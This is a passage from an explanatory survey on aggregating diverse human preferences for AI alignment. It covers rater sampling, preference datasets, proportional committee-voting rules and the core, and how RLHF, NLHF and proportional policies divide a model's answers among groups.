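Even a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 people gives imprecise estimates for small groups. A group that makes up 3% of the population would have 30 members in the sample. If half of them prefer A, the margin of error is about 18 points, so the group's true support for A could be anywhere between 32% and 68%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 members of the group, or a total sample of about 12,800 if the developer recruits each group in proportion to its share of the population.

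It is cheaper to recruit extra members of the small group and give each a lower weight. With 500 people from the 3% group and 500 from everyone else, the margin of error for the small group falls to about 4 points, but the effective sample size for questions about the whole population is only about 530. A developer therefore has to decide in advance which groups it needs to know about.

### Datasets that record who judged

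These corrections require data that record who gave each judgement. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links people's ratings of chatbot answers to detailed surveys about the raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger dataset, Community Alignment. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) contains judgements of computer-generated images of public spaces in Montreal.

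| | PRISM | Community Alignment | LIVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave judgements | 1,500 | 3,603 | 18 |
| Places | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Montreal |
| Judgements | 68,371 rated responses | 233,319 comparisons | 37,710 comparisons |
| Match to the population | Samples of about 300 in the UK and the US, by age, gender and ethnicity | Subset of 2,215, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None; the project worked with 30 community organisations |

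PRISM's participants talked to 21 language models in late 2023, and many chose to discuss controversial subjects such as abortion. The models are now obsolete, but Kirk and colleagues' simulation of a small group choosing one model for everybody is still instructive. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the UK and US samples, picked the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model, and models chosen only by men tended to suit everyone else less well.

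Average satisfaction can be a misleading way to judge a sample. In the US data, the models picked by groups of 100 white people tended to please the population more, on average, than those picked by 100 representative people, but they left non-white people worse off. No model suited most people either. When the most popular one appeared beside three others, US participants preferred it at most 45% of the time.

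Researchers still use PRISM. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, uses it because few datasets connect detailed profiles to judgements. Its participants were English-speaking online workers, disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of responses shown to raters can exclude people, just as the choice of raters can. They surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 in each of five countries. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations, and picked their favourite from four responses. Most sets included responses written to reflect opposing values, either traditional versus secular or security versus self-expression. People's preferences varied widely in every country, but the answers of the 21 language models tested did not. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned secular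 and self-expressive, a pattern that matched 41% of participants' preferences.

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement, and every candidate reply is secular. A religious rater cannot express a preference for a religious reply, and reweighting the ratings cannot recover that preference. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model produced four responses independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked the model for four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

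They also tested whether training could steer models towards each set of values, using another language model in place of human raters. Models trained on independently produced responses beat the originals about as often as chance, while those trained on deliberately varied responses did so about 70% to 90% of the time. The researchers then used deliberately varied responses to build Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts. That overlap lets researchers see how opinion divides on a single prompt, which PRISM rarely does.

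The LIVS project let people help set the criteria as well as make the judgements. Over two years, workshops with Montreal residents produced 634 ideas about good public spaces, which participants and researchers merged into six criteria, including accessibility, safety and inclusivity. Annotators then compared images on up to three criteria at a time, and Mushkani and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on the results. In 2,200 new comparisons, annotators preferred the tuned model in 32%, preferred the original in 14%, and were neutral in about half.

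The training method may explain part of that modest result. It needed one winner per pair, so if an annotator preferred the left image for safety and comfort but the right one for inclusivity, the researchers recorded a win for the left. The preference on inclusivity then had no influence, like the votes of an outvoted minority. LIVS has only 18 annotators, who were not randomly sampled, so it can reveal concerns that a global survey would miss but cannot show what share of Montreal residents hold them.

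### Fixed groups and inferred groups

Conitzer and colleagues distinguish groups that a designer forms before collecting feedback, such as the citizens of each country, from groups formed afterwards from people who gave similar answers. Demographic groups are the obvious choice for reweighting because a census gives their sizes. They work well for dividing influence over answers only if demographics explain much of the disagreement.

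In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographics help a language model predict how a person will rate a text. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained the model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, then added the person's age, gender, race and education, or an anonymous identity number. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics helped somewhat, but the identity number helped far more. For new people, demographics added almost nothing. The gain from demographics came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits, whom the model could identify by that combination.

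The other datasets support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found little variation between countries on their two value dimensions but a great deal within each country, so giving each country its own model would not resolve most of the disagreement. Mushkani and colleagues found that no single demographic factor dominated preferences.

Group differences can exist and matter even when group membership is a weak predictor of individual preferences. If 55% of one group and 45% of another equally large group prefer A, the groups have opposite majorities, but knowing someone's group raises the accuracy of a guess about their preference only from 50% to 55%. Demographics can matter more when a question concerns the group directly. In LIVS, participants with mobility difficulties typically gave images lower scores for accessibility or safety. Orlikowski and colleagues cite work suggesting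 that such effects are strongest when the content relates to the rater's identity, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic text.

Inferred groups follow the actual disagreements, so someone who dislikes emojis can be grouped with people of any age who share that view, and with different people on questions about religion. Many proportional voting rules need no group labels, because they protect any sufficiently large cohesive group, meaning a set of people who agree on at least some of the options.

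The disadvantage is that inferred groups depend on which questions are asked and how many groups the designer looks for. A designer who splits the population in two may merge a distinctive 5% into a larger group without noticing. Baum compares the problem to gerrymandering, where the same votes elect different parties depending on how officials draw the districts. Inferred groups also make it hard to hold anyone to account. For example, disabled people cannot check whether they are getting their share of influence if no group corresponds to them. The evidence therefore favours using people's answers to divide influence, and using demographics to recruit raters and check which groups lose out.

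### Requirements that do not divide into shares

Some stakeholders have requirements that a share of the system's answers cannot satisfy. If a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%, for example, a designer cannot partly satisfy it by keeping to the cap on a third of days. In *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (October 2026), Teh and Goldberg study how to choose a system when such requirements conflict.

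Their example is a chatbot with two versions. The strict version refuses 12% of harmless requests, but only 0.2% of risky prompts get a harmful reply from it. The lenient version refuses just 2%, but its rate of harmful replies is 1%. The developer can run a lottery, sending each conversation to a version at random with fixed probabilities. If a fraction x of conversations goes to the strict version, the average rates are

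harmful replies = 1 − 0.8x (in %)

refusals = 2 + 10x (in %)

Suppose a lottery chooses between two versions of an AI system, and x is the probability that it picks the more cautious one. A safety team accepts at most 0.5% harmful replies, so x must be at least 62.5%. A hospital accepts at most 9% refusals, so x can be at most 70%. Neither version alone meets both limits, but a lottery with x at two-thirds does. If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%, x must be at least 87.5%, and no lottery between these versions can meet all three limits.

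A compromise makes sense when stakeholders want shares of the answers, because a group that wants 40% and gets 35% has most of what it wanted. A stakeholder with a threshold, however, gains nothing when its requirement is nearly met. Halfway between 70% and 87.5%, the chatbot gives harmful replies to 0.37% of risky prompts and refuses 9.9% of harmless requests, so both the regulator and the hospital reject it. Fully meeting one requirement can therefore be better than nearly meeting two.

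Teh and Goldberg therefore look for the lottery that the fewest stakeholders reject. They count rejections instead of adding up how far each requirement is missed, because a small total could still leave many people's requirements narrowly unmet. In the example, the minimum is one rejection, and the method counts a rejection by the regulator the same as one by the hospital. If a second hospital with the same limit joined, the lottery with the fewest rejections would break the regulator's cap. A developer legally bound by the cap would have to exclude lotteries that break it, then minimise rejections among the rest.

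Treating a regulator's demand as a threshold gives the regulator a veto, regardless of how many people it represents. A veto needs a stronger justification than a proportional share of influence, such as a law or a basic right, because each veto narrows the options for everyone else, and a few can leave none. Thresholds also give people a reason to overstate their demands. A hospital that could accept a 12% refusal rate has a reason to insist on 9%, whereas a group whose share depends on its size gains nothing by asking for more.

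Stakeholders may be unable or unwilling to explain their requirements, as when a customer keeps its test data private. In Teh and Goldberg's method, the developer proposes lotteries over versions of the system, and each stakeholder answers only yes or no. If there are only a few versions, a computer can find the best lottery efficiently once it knows the requirements. But Teh and Goldberg proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the best result when there are many versions.

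Which stakeholders the developer consults matters more than how cleverly it questions them. Suppose there are 500 stakeholders and three versions, and the developer always consults the same 100, who accept any mixture of the first two versions. Whatever mixture it picks, the other 400 might all reject it because they accept only the first version, or only the second. One of those versions would have satisfied everyone, but the developer could not tell which. Teh and Goldberg proved that no fixed procedure for choosing questions avoids this worst case when there are at least three versions. Consulting stakeholders chosen at random does give a guarantee for those not consulted, and the number needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the population. In their simulations with 500 stakeholders, consulting 100 at random led to only about eight more rejections than the best possible mixture.

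## Voting rules that give groups their share

Once a developer knows what its stakeholders want, it needs a rule for turning their preferences into a decision. Researchers have mostly studied such rules for electing committees, where voters mark the candidates they approve and the rule picks a fixed number of winners. The candidates can be people, but they can also be responses for a slate (a fixed number of responses that together represent a population), comments under a news story, or models for an ensemble (a small weighted set of models that work together).

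Suppose ten voters choose five items. Five voters approve only the A items, three only the B items and two only the C items, and there are at least five items of each kind. The simplest rule picks the five items with the most approvals. These are all A items, so half the voters get nothing they approve. *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* (2026) notes that this rule maximises utilitarian welfare, which is the number of chosen items each voter approves, added up over all voters. In this example, the total is 25.

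### Approvals that count for less each time

In 1895 the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed a rule now known as proportional approval voting (PAV). A voter adds 1 to a set's score for the first item in it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. PAV picks the set with the highest total:

score = sum over all voters of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u)

Here u is the number of chosen items that the voter approves. Finding the best set can take a computer a very long time when there are many items, so Thiele also suggested a step-by-step version that adds one item per round. In each round, a voter counts as 1 if they approve none of the items chosen so far, 1/2 if they approve one, and 1/3 if they approve two. The table shows the support for another item of each kind.

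| Round | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | B |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | A |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 2 | C |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1 | A |

The result is three A items, one B and one C. Exact shares would be 2.5, 1.5 and 1, so some rounding is needed, and here it favours the largest group. Full PAV picks the same combination, which scores 14.17, compared with 14 for two A items, two B and one C. Total approvals fall from 25 to 20, but every voter now gets at least one item.

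### An item that everyone approves

If the options also include an item U that all ten voters approve, PAV picks U first, then two A items, one B item and a third A item. The C supporters no longer get an item of their own, because the selection of U halves their weight. In the last round, their support for a C item is only 1, compared with 1.25 for another A item.

*Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) recounts that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén objected to this feature of Thiele's rule in 1899. He argued that the rule favours the larger party whenever parties share a candidate, and so discourages small parties from agreeing on a shared candidate. The same problem arises with the ten voters, because the two C supporters gain by hiding their approval of U. PAV then elects U, two A items, one B and one C, which gives them two items they like instead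 of one.

Peters and Skowron proposed an alternative, the method of equal shares. Each voter has a budget of 1, and each item costs the quota, which is the number of voters per place:

quota = n/k

With n = 10 voters and k = 5 places, the quota is 2. An item's supporters split its price equally, except that anyone who cannot afford an equal share pays whatever they have left and the others cover the difference. In each round, the method buys the item whose largest individual payment is smallest.

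1. All ten voters pay 0.2 each for U and have 0.8 left.
2. The five A supporters buy two A items, paying 0.4 each per item, and run out of money.
3. The three B supporters buy one B item for 0.67 each.
4. The two C supporters have 1.6 between them, which is 0.4 too little, so one place stays empty.

One way to fill the last place is to keep giving every voter the same extra income until some group can afford an item. Phragmén's rule works this way from the start. C's supporters need only 0.2 more each, less than any other group, so C takes the last place.

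| Rule | Without U | With U | Approved items per A, B and C supporter, with U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting approvals | 5 A | U, 4 A | 5, 1, 1 |
| PAV | 3 A, 1 B, 1 C | U, 3 A, 1 B | 4, 2, 1 |
| Equal shares | 3 A, 1 B, 1 C | U, 2 A, 1 B, 1 C | 3, 2, 2 |

The two proportional rules differ in how much U reduces a voter's claim to further items. PAV counts U as a whole item for every voter. Under equal shares, each voter paid only a tenth of U's price, so the C supporters keep 80% of their budget. A designer who wants groups to look for common ground therefore has a good reason to prefer equal shares.

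Expanding approvals is a similar method for voters who rank items. At first each voter supports only their top choice. If no item's supporters have enough budget between them to meet the quota, every voter adds their next choice, and so on down the rankings. Suppose the three B supporters rank three B items in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. With only top choices counted, each B item has one supporter, whose budget of 1 is too small to meet the quota. Once second choices count, each item has two supporters, whose combined budget of 2 is enough. The group gets a place even though its members have different favourites.

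The three B supporters form a solid coalition, a group of voters who all rank the same set of items above everything else, though possibly in different orders within the set. Proportionality for solid coalitions requires that a coalition of at least ℓ quotas of voters gets at least ℓ items from its set, or the whole set if the set has fewer than ℓ items. Expanding approvals always satisfies this requirement.

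### Guarantees for groups that agree

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) defines two guarantees for approval ballots, neither of which needs party labels. One of them, justified representation, requires that if a quota of voters (at least n/k) all approve some item, at least one of those voters approves something in the chosen set. Choosing five A items breaks this rule because the two C supporters make up a quota and approve none of the chosen items.

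Repeatedly picking the item that the most still-unrepresented voters approve always satisfies justified representation. Suppose there are n voters and k places, and at least n/k voters approve the same item, but none of the items any of them approve is picked. Their shared item was available in every round, so each winner must have had at least n/k unrepresented supporters. After k rounds, all n voters would be represented, which contradicts the assumption. Step-by-step PAV satisfies justified representation with up to five places but can fail with six or more. In one of Aziz and colleagues' examples, with ten places and 1,199 voters, 120 voters who agree on an item get nothing, although the quota is 119.9.

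Justified representation guarantees a group of 90% no more than a group of 20%. Extended justified representation gives larger groups a stronger guarantee. If a group of at least ℓ quotas agrees on at least ℓ items, some member must approve at least ℓ of the chosen items. Other researchers proposed a weaker version, proportional justified representation, which requires only that the chosen set contain ℓ items that each have the approval of someone in the group, not necessarily the same person. Peters and Skowron show how weak this is with an example in which five voters fill five places, and each approves one private item and the same five shared ones. The weaker version allows a set of the five private items, which gives everyone one item they like. The extended version rules it out, because the shared items would give everyone five.

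PAV always provides extended justified representation. Suppose a group of ℓ quotas agrees on ℓ items, but every member approves at most ℓ − 1 of the chosen ones. At least one of their common items is then missing, and adding it raises the PAV score by at least 1/ℓ per member, or n/k in total. The set now has k + 1 items. If a voter approves j of them, removing any one of those j lowers that voter's contribution to the score by 1/j. The losses from removing each item separately therefore add up to at most 1 per voter, or n overall. Removing the least valuable item lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1), which is less than n/k. The swap would raise the score, so PAV would not have chosen the original set.

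The extended version guarantees ℓ items to only one member of a group because no rule can guarantee them to every member. Suppose twelve voters are choosing three of four items. Each item has two supporters who approve nothing else, and the other four voters each approve two items, so that every item has four supporters in total. The quota is four, so each item's supporters have a claim to one of the three places, but one item must be left out, and its two exclusive supporters get nothing.

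### The core

The core extends the same idea to groups that agree only in part. A group can object to the chosen set if it could use its share of the places to make every member better off. Formally, a group S can object if there is another set of items, T, such that S contains at least |T| × n/k voters and each of them approves more items in T than in the chosen set. A set is in the core if no group can object to it.

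Peters and Skowron give an example in which PAV misses the core. Six voters fill twelve places, so each voter's share is two places. Voters 1 to 3 all approve the same three items, and each also approves one private item. Voters 4 to 6 approve three private items each. PAV picks the three shared items and all nine items approved by voters 4 to 6, so every voter gets three approved items. But voters 1 to 3 are half the electorate, and their six places would fit the three shared items and their three private ones, giving each of them four. Equal shares picks those six items and gives voters 4 to 6 two each.

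The core does not obviously give the fairer answer here. PAV gives everyone the same satisfaction, while equal shares gives everyone the same buying power and so rewards voters 1 to 3 for sharing tastes. Peters and Skowron describe these as two kinds of proportionality, one of welfare and one of power. They proved that no rule can always reach the core if it depends only on how many approved items each voter gets. They also showed that PAV is never far from the core, because no group can use its share to more than double every member's number of approved items.

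For years nobody knew whether a set in the core always exists. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) lists special cases that researchers had settled, such as elections with at most eight places or 15 items. In September 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that with approval ballots such a set always exists and that a computer can find one efficiently. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with the researchers, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the existence theorem.

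The proof again gives each voter a budget of 1. Voters spend some of it on chosen items they approve and keep the rest in reserve. The set is in the core if there are payments that meet three conditions:

- No voter pays more for an item than they keep in reserve.
- No chosen item collects more than the quota.
- The supporters of each losing item together hold less than the quota in reserve.

Suppose a group wants to replace the chosen set with T, and each member pays what they already pay for any chosen items in T, plus their reserve for each new item they approve. Every member approves more items in T than in the chosen set and pays at least as much for each new item as for one they give up, so each member pays at least 1. But together the members pay no more than the quota for any item in T, and less than the quota for each new one. The group therefore has fewer than |T| quotas of members,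 which is too few to claim T.

PAV corresponds to an even split, in which a voter with u approved items contributes 1/(u + 1) to each and keeps the same amount in reserve. In the twelve-place example, voters 1 to 3 each contribute 1/4 to every shared item. Each shared item therefore receives 3/4, more than the quota of 1/2, so these voters are contributing more than needed. The new rule, which Becker and colleagues call the harmonic entropy rule, keeps contributions as even as possible without letting any item's total exceed the quota.

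| Guarantee | Who has a claim | What they get | Rules that always provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified representation | One quota who approve a common item | One member approves a chosen item | PAV, equal shares |
| Proportional justified representation | ℓ quotas who approve ℓ common items | ℓ chosen items, each with a supporter in the group | PAV, equal shares, Phragmén's rule |
| Extended justified representation | ℓ quotas who approve ℓ common items | One member approves ℓ chosen items | PAV, equal shares |
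| Proportionality for solid coalitions | ℓ quotas who rank the same items on top | ℓ of those items | Expanding approvals |
| Core | Any ℓ quotas | No other ℓ items would be better for every member | Harmonic entropy rule |

The existence theorem assumes that voters care only about how many approved items they get. If they can rank whole sets in any order, perhaps because two items are useful only together, the core can be empty. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (Song and Nguyen, 2026) proves that an approximate version always exists, in which a group needs more than 6.24 times the usual number of voters to object. With five places, this protects nobody, because 6.24 times the usual fifth of voters is more than the whole population. With 100 places, it would protect a group of about 6% of voters that wants one item.

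### Lotteries and compromises

If the outcome is a lottery, an older way to reach the core is to maximise the product of everyone's utilities, known as the Nash product or Nash welfare. If uᵢ(p) is voter i's average utility under lottery p, this is the same as maximising the sum of log uᵢ(p) over all voters.

Suppose p is the best lottery and q is any other. A tiny step from p towards q cannot raise the sum of logarithms, which implies

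sum over all voters of uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p) ≤ n

Suppose a group of s voters assigns its share of the probability, s/n, to q. If the remaining probability gives its members no utility, each member i gets (s/n) × uᵢ(q). If every member did better than under p, uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p) would exceed n/s for each of them. These s ratios alone would bring the sum above n, which is impossible. No group can object, so p is in the core.

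For the ten voters, the Nash lottery draws an A item 50% of the time, a B item 30% and a C item 20%, with no rounding. If U is available, the lottery always picks U. PAV behaves similarly because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u grows almost like a logarithm, but it can only allocate whole places.

The same lottery shows when to choose a compromise. Suppose 60% of people want answer A and 40% want answer B. Each group values its own answer at 1 and the other's at 0, and both value a compromise at v.

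| Value of the compromise | Nash lottery | Average for the 60% | Average for the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.4 | A 60%, B 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| v = 0.55 | A 11%, compromise 89% | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| v = 0.8 | Compromise 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each group always gets at least what its share of the probability would give it, which is 0.6 for the larger group and 0.4 for the smaller. The lottery switches to the compromise only when the compromise is good enough, so a designer does not have to decide in advance whether to divide the answers between the groups or settle on one that everyone likes.

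The designer needs numerical utilities, which people can misstate. Multiplying all of one's numbers by ten has no effect, because it multiplies the product by the same factor for every lottery. But a group can benefit from understating the compromise's value. If the compromise is really worth 0.8 to everyone but the 60% all report 0.4, the lottery selects A a third of the time. The larger group's true average utility rises from 0.80 to 0.87, while the smaller group's falls to 0.53.

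### What representation costs

Requiring a slate to represent people could force worse items onto it. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of quality for online comments. The data came from two sessions in summer 2024 on Remesh, a platform where participants answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. A representative sample of Americans discussed campus protests through ten questions, each with 105 to 310 participants and about as many comments.

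For each question, the researchers picked the eight comments with the highest total score, then a set of eight that also satisfied justified representation. A comment's score was its number of approvals (engagement), its lowest approval rate among left-, centre- and right-leaning participants (diverse approval), or its average rating on seven qualities such as respect and reasoning. Google's Perspective classifier estimates these qualities from the text alone.

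| Score | Questions where the top eight already satisfied justified representation | Participants who approved none of the eight | Top score divided by score with the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 3 of 10 | 18%, falling to 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 5 of 10 | 15%, falling to 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier | 10 of 10 | 5%, falling to 2% | 1.12 |

A ratio of 1.05 means the score fell by about 5%. The paper's main text gives a ratio of 1.18 for the classifier, but its figures for the ten questions average 1.12.

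Even these ratios overstate how much the requirement lowers scores. Revel and colleagues used a fast method that first picks widely approved comments until no group has a complaint, then fills the remaining places by score. It does this even when the top eight comments by score already meet the requirement. The classifier's top eight met it on every question, so the fast method caused the whole loss there. Counting the ratio as 1 wherever the top eight met the requirement lowers the averages for engagement and diverse approval to about 1.03.

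The loss of diverse approval was small because one or two comments were enough to satisfy the requirement on every question, which left at least six places for the highest scorers. In the worst case, with eight places, the requirement can reduce diverse approval to an eighth of its maximum. But if the population splits into g groups, each with a comment that all its members approve, one place per group is enough to satisfy the requirement. With k places, the maximum diverse approval is then at most k/(k − g) times what is achievable under the requirement, or 1.33 times for two groups and eight places.

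These results concern the weakest guarantee in the family. Selecting one comment out of eight could satisfy it for a group of 40%, even though the group's proportional share would be about three. Giving the group all three might involve a larger trade-off. Participants voted on only a few comments each, so most of the approvals came from Remesh's predictions. The researchers also re-ranked old comments without showing anyone the new rankings, so the study provides no evidence of how people would have reacted.

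### Who has no claim

All these guarantees apply only to groups that meet the quota. With five places, a group of 15% is not guaranteed any of them, even if all its members agree. Adding places lowers the quota, but a group of 3% is guaranteed a place only if there are at least 34.

A large group whose members don't agree may also get nothing. Suppose four of the ten voters dislike everything the other six approve, but each of the four likes a different item. Together they have two quotas' worth of votes, yet no item they like has more than one supporter. Even the core guarantees them nothing, because no two items would make all four better off. People who object to a chatbot's answers for different reasons, and want different things instead, could be in this position. And no rule can pick an item that nobody put forward, such as the religious replies missing from most of the sets that Zhang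 and colleagues tested.

With a single place, the quota is the entire population. Justified representation then rules out an answer only if nobody approves it and everybody approves another, so it doesn't protect a 40% minority. A lottery can still give each group its share, because a designer can divide probability into shares of any size.

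## Training one model to answer in proportion

A language model's policy is already a lottery over responses, so a developer could in principle train a single model to give each group its share of the answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and people rank them in three ways:

- 45% rank A first, B second and C third.
- 35% rank B first, C second and A third.
- 20% rank C first, B second and A third.

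A model that answered in proportion to first choices would give A 45% of the time, B 35% and C 20%. RLHF without a penalty gives B every time, and so does an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF).

### Why B gets every answer

When people disagree about three or more responses, the reward model ranks the responses by Borda count. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to another response chosen at random. 55% of people prefer B to A and 80% prefer B to C, so B scores the average, 67.5%. A scores 45% and C scores 37.5%.

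Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF, and Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. Training adjusts each response's score until no small change improves the fit. At that point, the predicted win rate of each response y equals its actual win rate:

average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−[r(y) − r(z)]) = share of comparisons that y wins

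Here z runs over all the responses, and y counts as tying with itself. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Without a penalty, a model trained with RLHF therefore always answers B. Even at β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives each response equal probability, B makes up 99.8% of the answers.

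The Borda count rewards broad acceptability. Halpern and colleagues report critics' objection that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. It can even rank another option above the one most people put first. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across each person's pairwise comparisons, red wins seven, blue six and green two, so red comes first although three of the five prefer blue. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would win by three to two.

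Developers who replace each split with the majority's choice before training get another rule, Copeland's, which counts how many majority contests each response wins. Of the three responses above, A comes last under this rule because it loses to both B and C, even though it is the most common first choice.

NLHF compares responses instead of scoring them. Two policies each propose a response, and a randomly chosen person picks the one they prefer. The goal of training is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues showed that this policy is a maximal lottery, a rule social choice theorists already knew. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, that response is a Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery always picks it. B is a Condorcet winner because it beats A by 55% to 45% and C by 80% to 20%.

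Maximal lotteries have advantages. In the five-person example, NLHF picks blue. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lists others, including that adding near-copies of one option doesn't change the probabilities of unrelated options. But a Condorcet winner may be the favourite of very few people. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kihyun Kim and three colleagues describe a population divided almost evenly between many responses. Suppose there are ten responses, and 11% of people rank one first, 9% rank another first, and 10% rank each of the other eight first. Suppose also that everyone is indifferent between all the responses except their favourite. The favourite of the 11% narrowly beats every rival, so both RLHF and NLHF choose it every time.

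### Drawing one person's first choice

One rule that always matches the population exactly is to draw a person at random and give that person's first choice. Social choice theorists call this random dictatorship because whoever is drawn decides alone. In the example, it gives A 45% of the time, B 35% and C 20%.

Random dictatorship is also strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying. Your ballot matters only if the draw picks you, and then you get whatever you named. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for systems that choose between two options, a single trained model can have the same average effect on each person as holding a separate draw for every request. The proof assumes that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features.

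Any split by first choices can miss a good compromise, and the loss can be very large. Suppose 100 people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them, and they all value the same second choice at 0.9 and everything else at 0. Random dictatorship gives each person an average of 0.01, while the shared second choice would give everyone 0.9. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) measures this loss by dividing the highest achievable total satisfaction by the total under the rule. In the standard model, the worst-case ratio grows roughly as m^(3/2), where m is the number of options. This matters for language models because people's favourites may be spread across many possible responses.

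### Why comparisons do not reveal the shares

To use random dictatorship, a developer needs to know people's first choices. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal them once there are more than two responses. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations:

| Population | First choice A | First choice B | First choice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third each rank A-B-C, B-A-C and C-A-B | 33% | 33% | 33% |
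| Two-thirds rank A-B-C and one-third C-B-A | 67% | 0% | 33% |

In both populations, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer A to C, and two-thirds prefer B to C. Any method that uses only these figures must treat the populations identically, even though a third of people in one population like B best and nobody in the other does.

Developers can avoid the problem by asking raters to pick their favourite of several responses, as Zhang and colleagues did, or to rank them all. But many existing datasets contain only pooled comparisons, from which a method can at best narrow down the possible shares.

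Kim and colleagues use a simple upper bound. Everyone whose first choice is response i prefers it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed the response's support against its most successful rival:

uᵢ = the smallest share of people who prefer response i to any one rival

For A, the bound is 0.45, its support against either rival. B has 55% support against A and 80% against C, so its bound is 0.55. C has only 20% support against B, so its bound is 0.20. The policy gives each response a probability proportional to its bound:

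π(yᵢ) = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

M is the number of responses. The bounds here add up to 1.20, so the policy divides each of them by 1.20.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's first choices | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Bound | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Policy | 37.5% | 45.8% | 16.7% |
| Policy divided by first choices | 0.83 | 1.31 | 0.83 |

### What the policy guarantees

Kim and colleagues call their main requirement population-proportional alignment. It sets a minimum, α, for the ratio in the last row of the table. A rule meets the requirement if it gives every response a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank that response first. The minimum must be greater than zero and may depend on the population. At α = 1, each response's probability equals that share. Random dictatorship always achieves this, while RLHF without a penalty and NLHF can give zero probability to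 a response that a large group ranks first.

The new policy's guarantee follows directly from the bounds. Each uᵢ is at least as large as the true share wᵢ, so

π(yᵢ) / wᵢ ≥ 1 / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

In the example, the guarantee is 1/1.20, or 0.83, which is exactly what the supporters of A and C get. A developer can calculate this figure from the comparisons without knowing the true shares. With two responses, the bounds equal the true shares, which add up to 1, so the policy is exactly proportional.

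The guarantee can become weak as the number of responses grows. Suppose every comparison splits people 50/50. One response might still be the first choice of half the population and the last choice of the other half, but the data don't show which one. The safest policy gives each of the M responses a probability of 1/M, so the half that prefers that response might get only 2/M of its share. No method that relies on comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of a group's share in every case, and the policy of Kim and colleagues always achieves at least that much. For any two responses, the bounds add up to at most 1, because the two groups in a comparison make up the whole population. Adding this up over all pairs shows that the M bounds total at most M/2. The method is therefore the best possible in the worst case, but with ten responses it guarantees only a fifth of a group's share.

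The guarantee also sets no limit on over-representation. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, 60% of people rank C first, 30% A and 10% B. B does moderately well in every comparison, so its bound is 0.4, while A's is 0.3. The policy gives B 31% of the answers and A 23%, although A has three times as many supporters.

Near-copies cause a more serious problem. Suppose the developer replaces B in the original example with ten slightly different wordings of B, and people are evenly divided between any two of them. Each wording has a bound of 0.5. Together they get 88% of the answers, up from 46%, although B is still the first choice of only 35% of people. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies are harder to merge before training than exact copies. A developer who uses this method should therefore group responses by meaning before calculating the bounds.

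### How much a group can gain by lying

The other new requirement, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Kim and colleagues give an example under the Borda count in which 45% of people rank B first and A second, but A wins. If the 45% pretend to rank A last, B gets every answer. Under NLHF, one of three almost equal groups can make its favourite nearly certain to win by lying about how it ranks the other two responses.

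Under the new policy, a group does best to report its first choice honestly, because this keeps its own bound as high as possible. It can still rearrange its lower choices to reduce the other responses' bounds, but no bound can fall below the share of people who really rank that response first. These shares add up to 1 − w_k, where w_k is the group's own share, so the group's favourite gets at most

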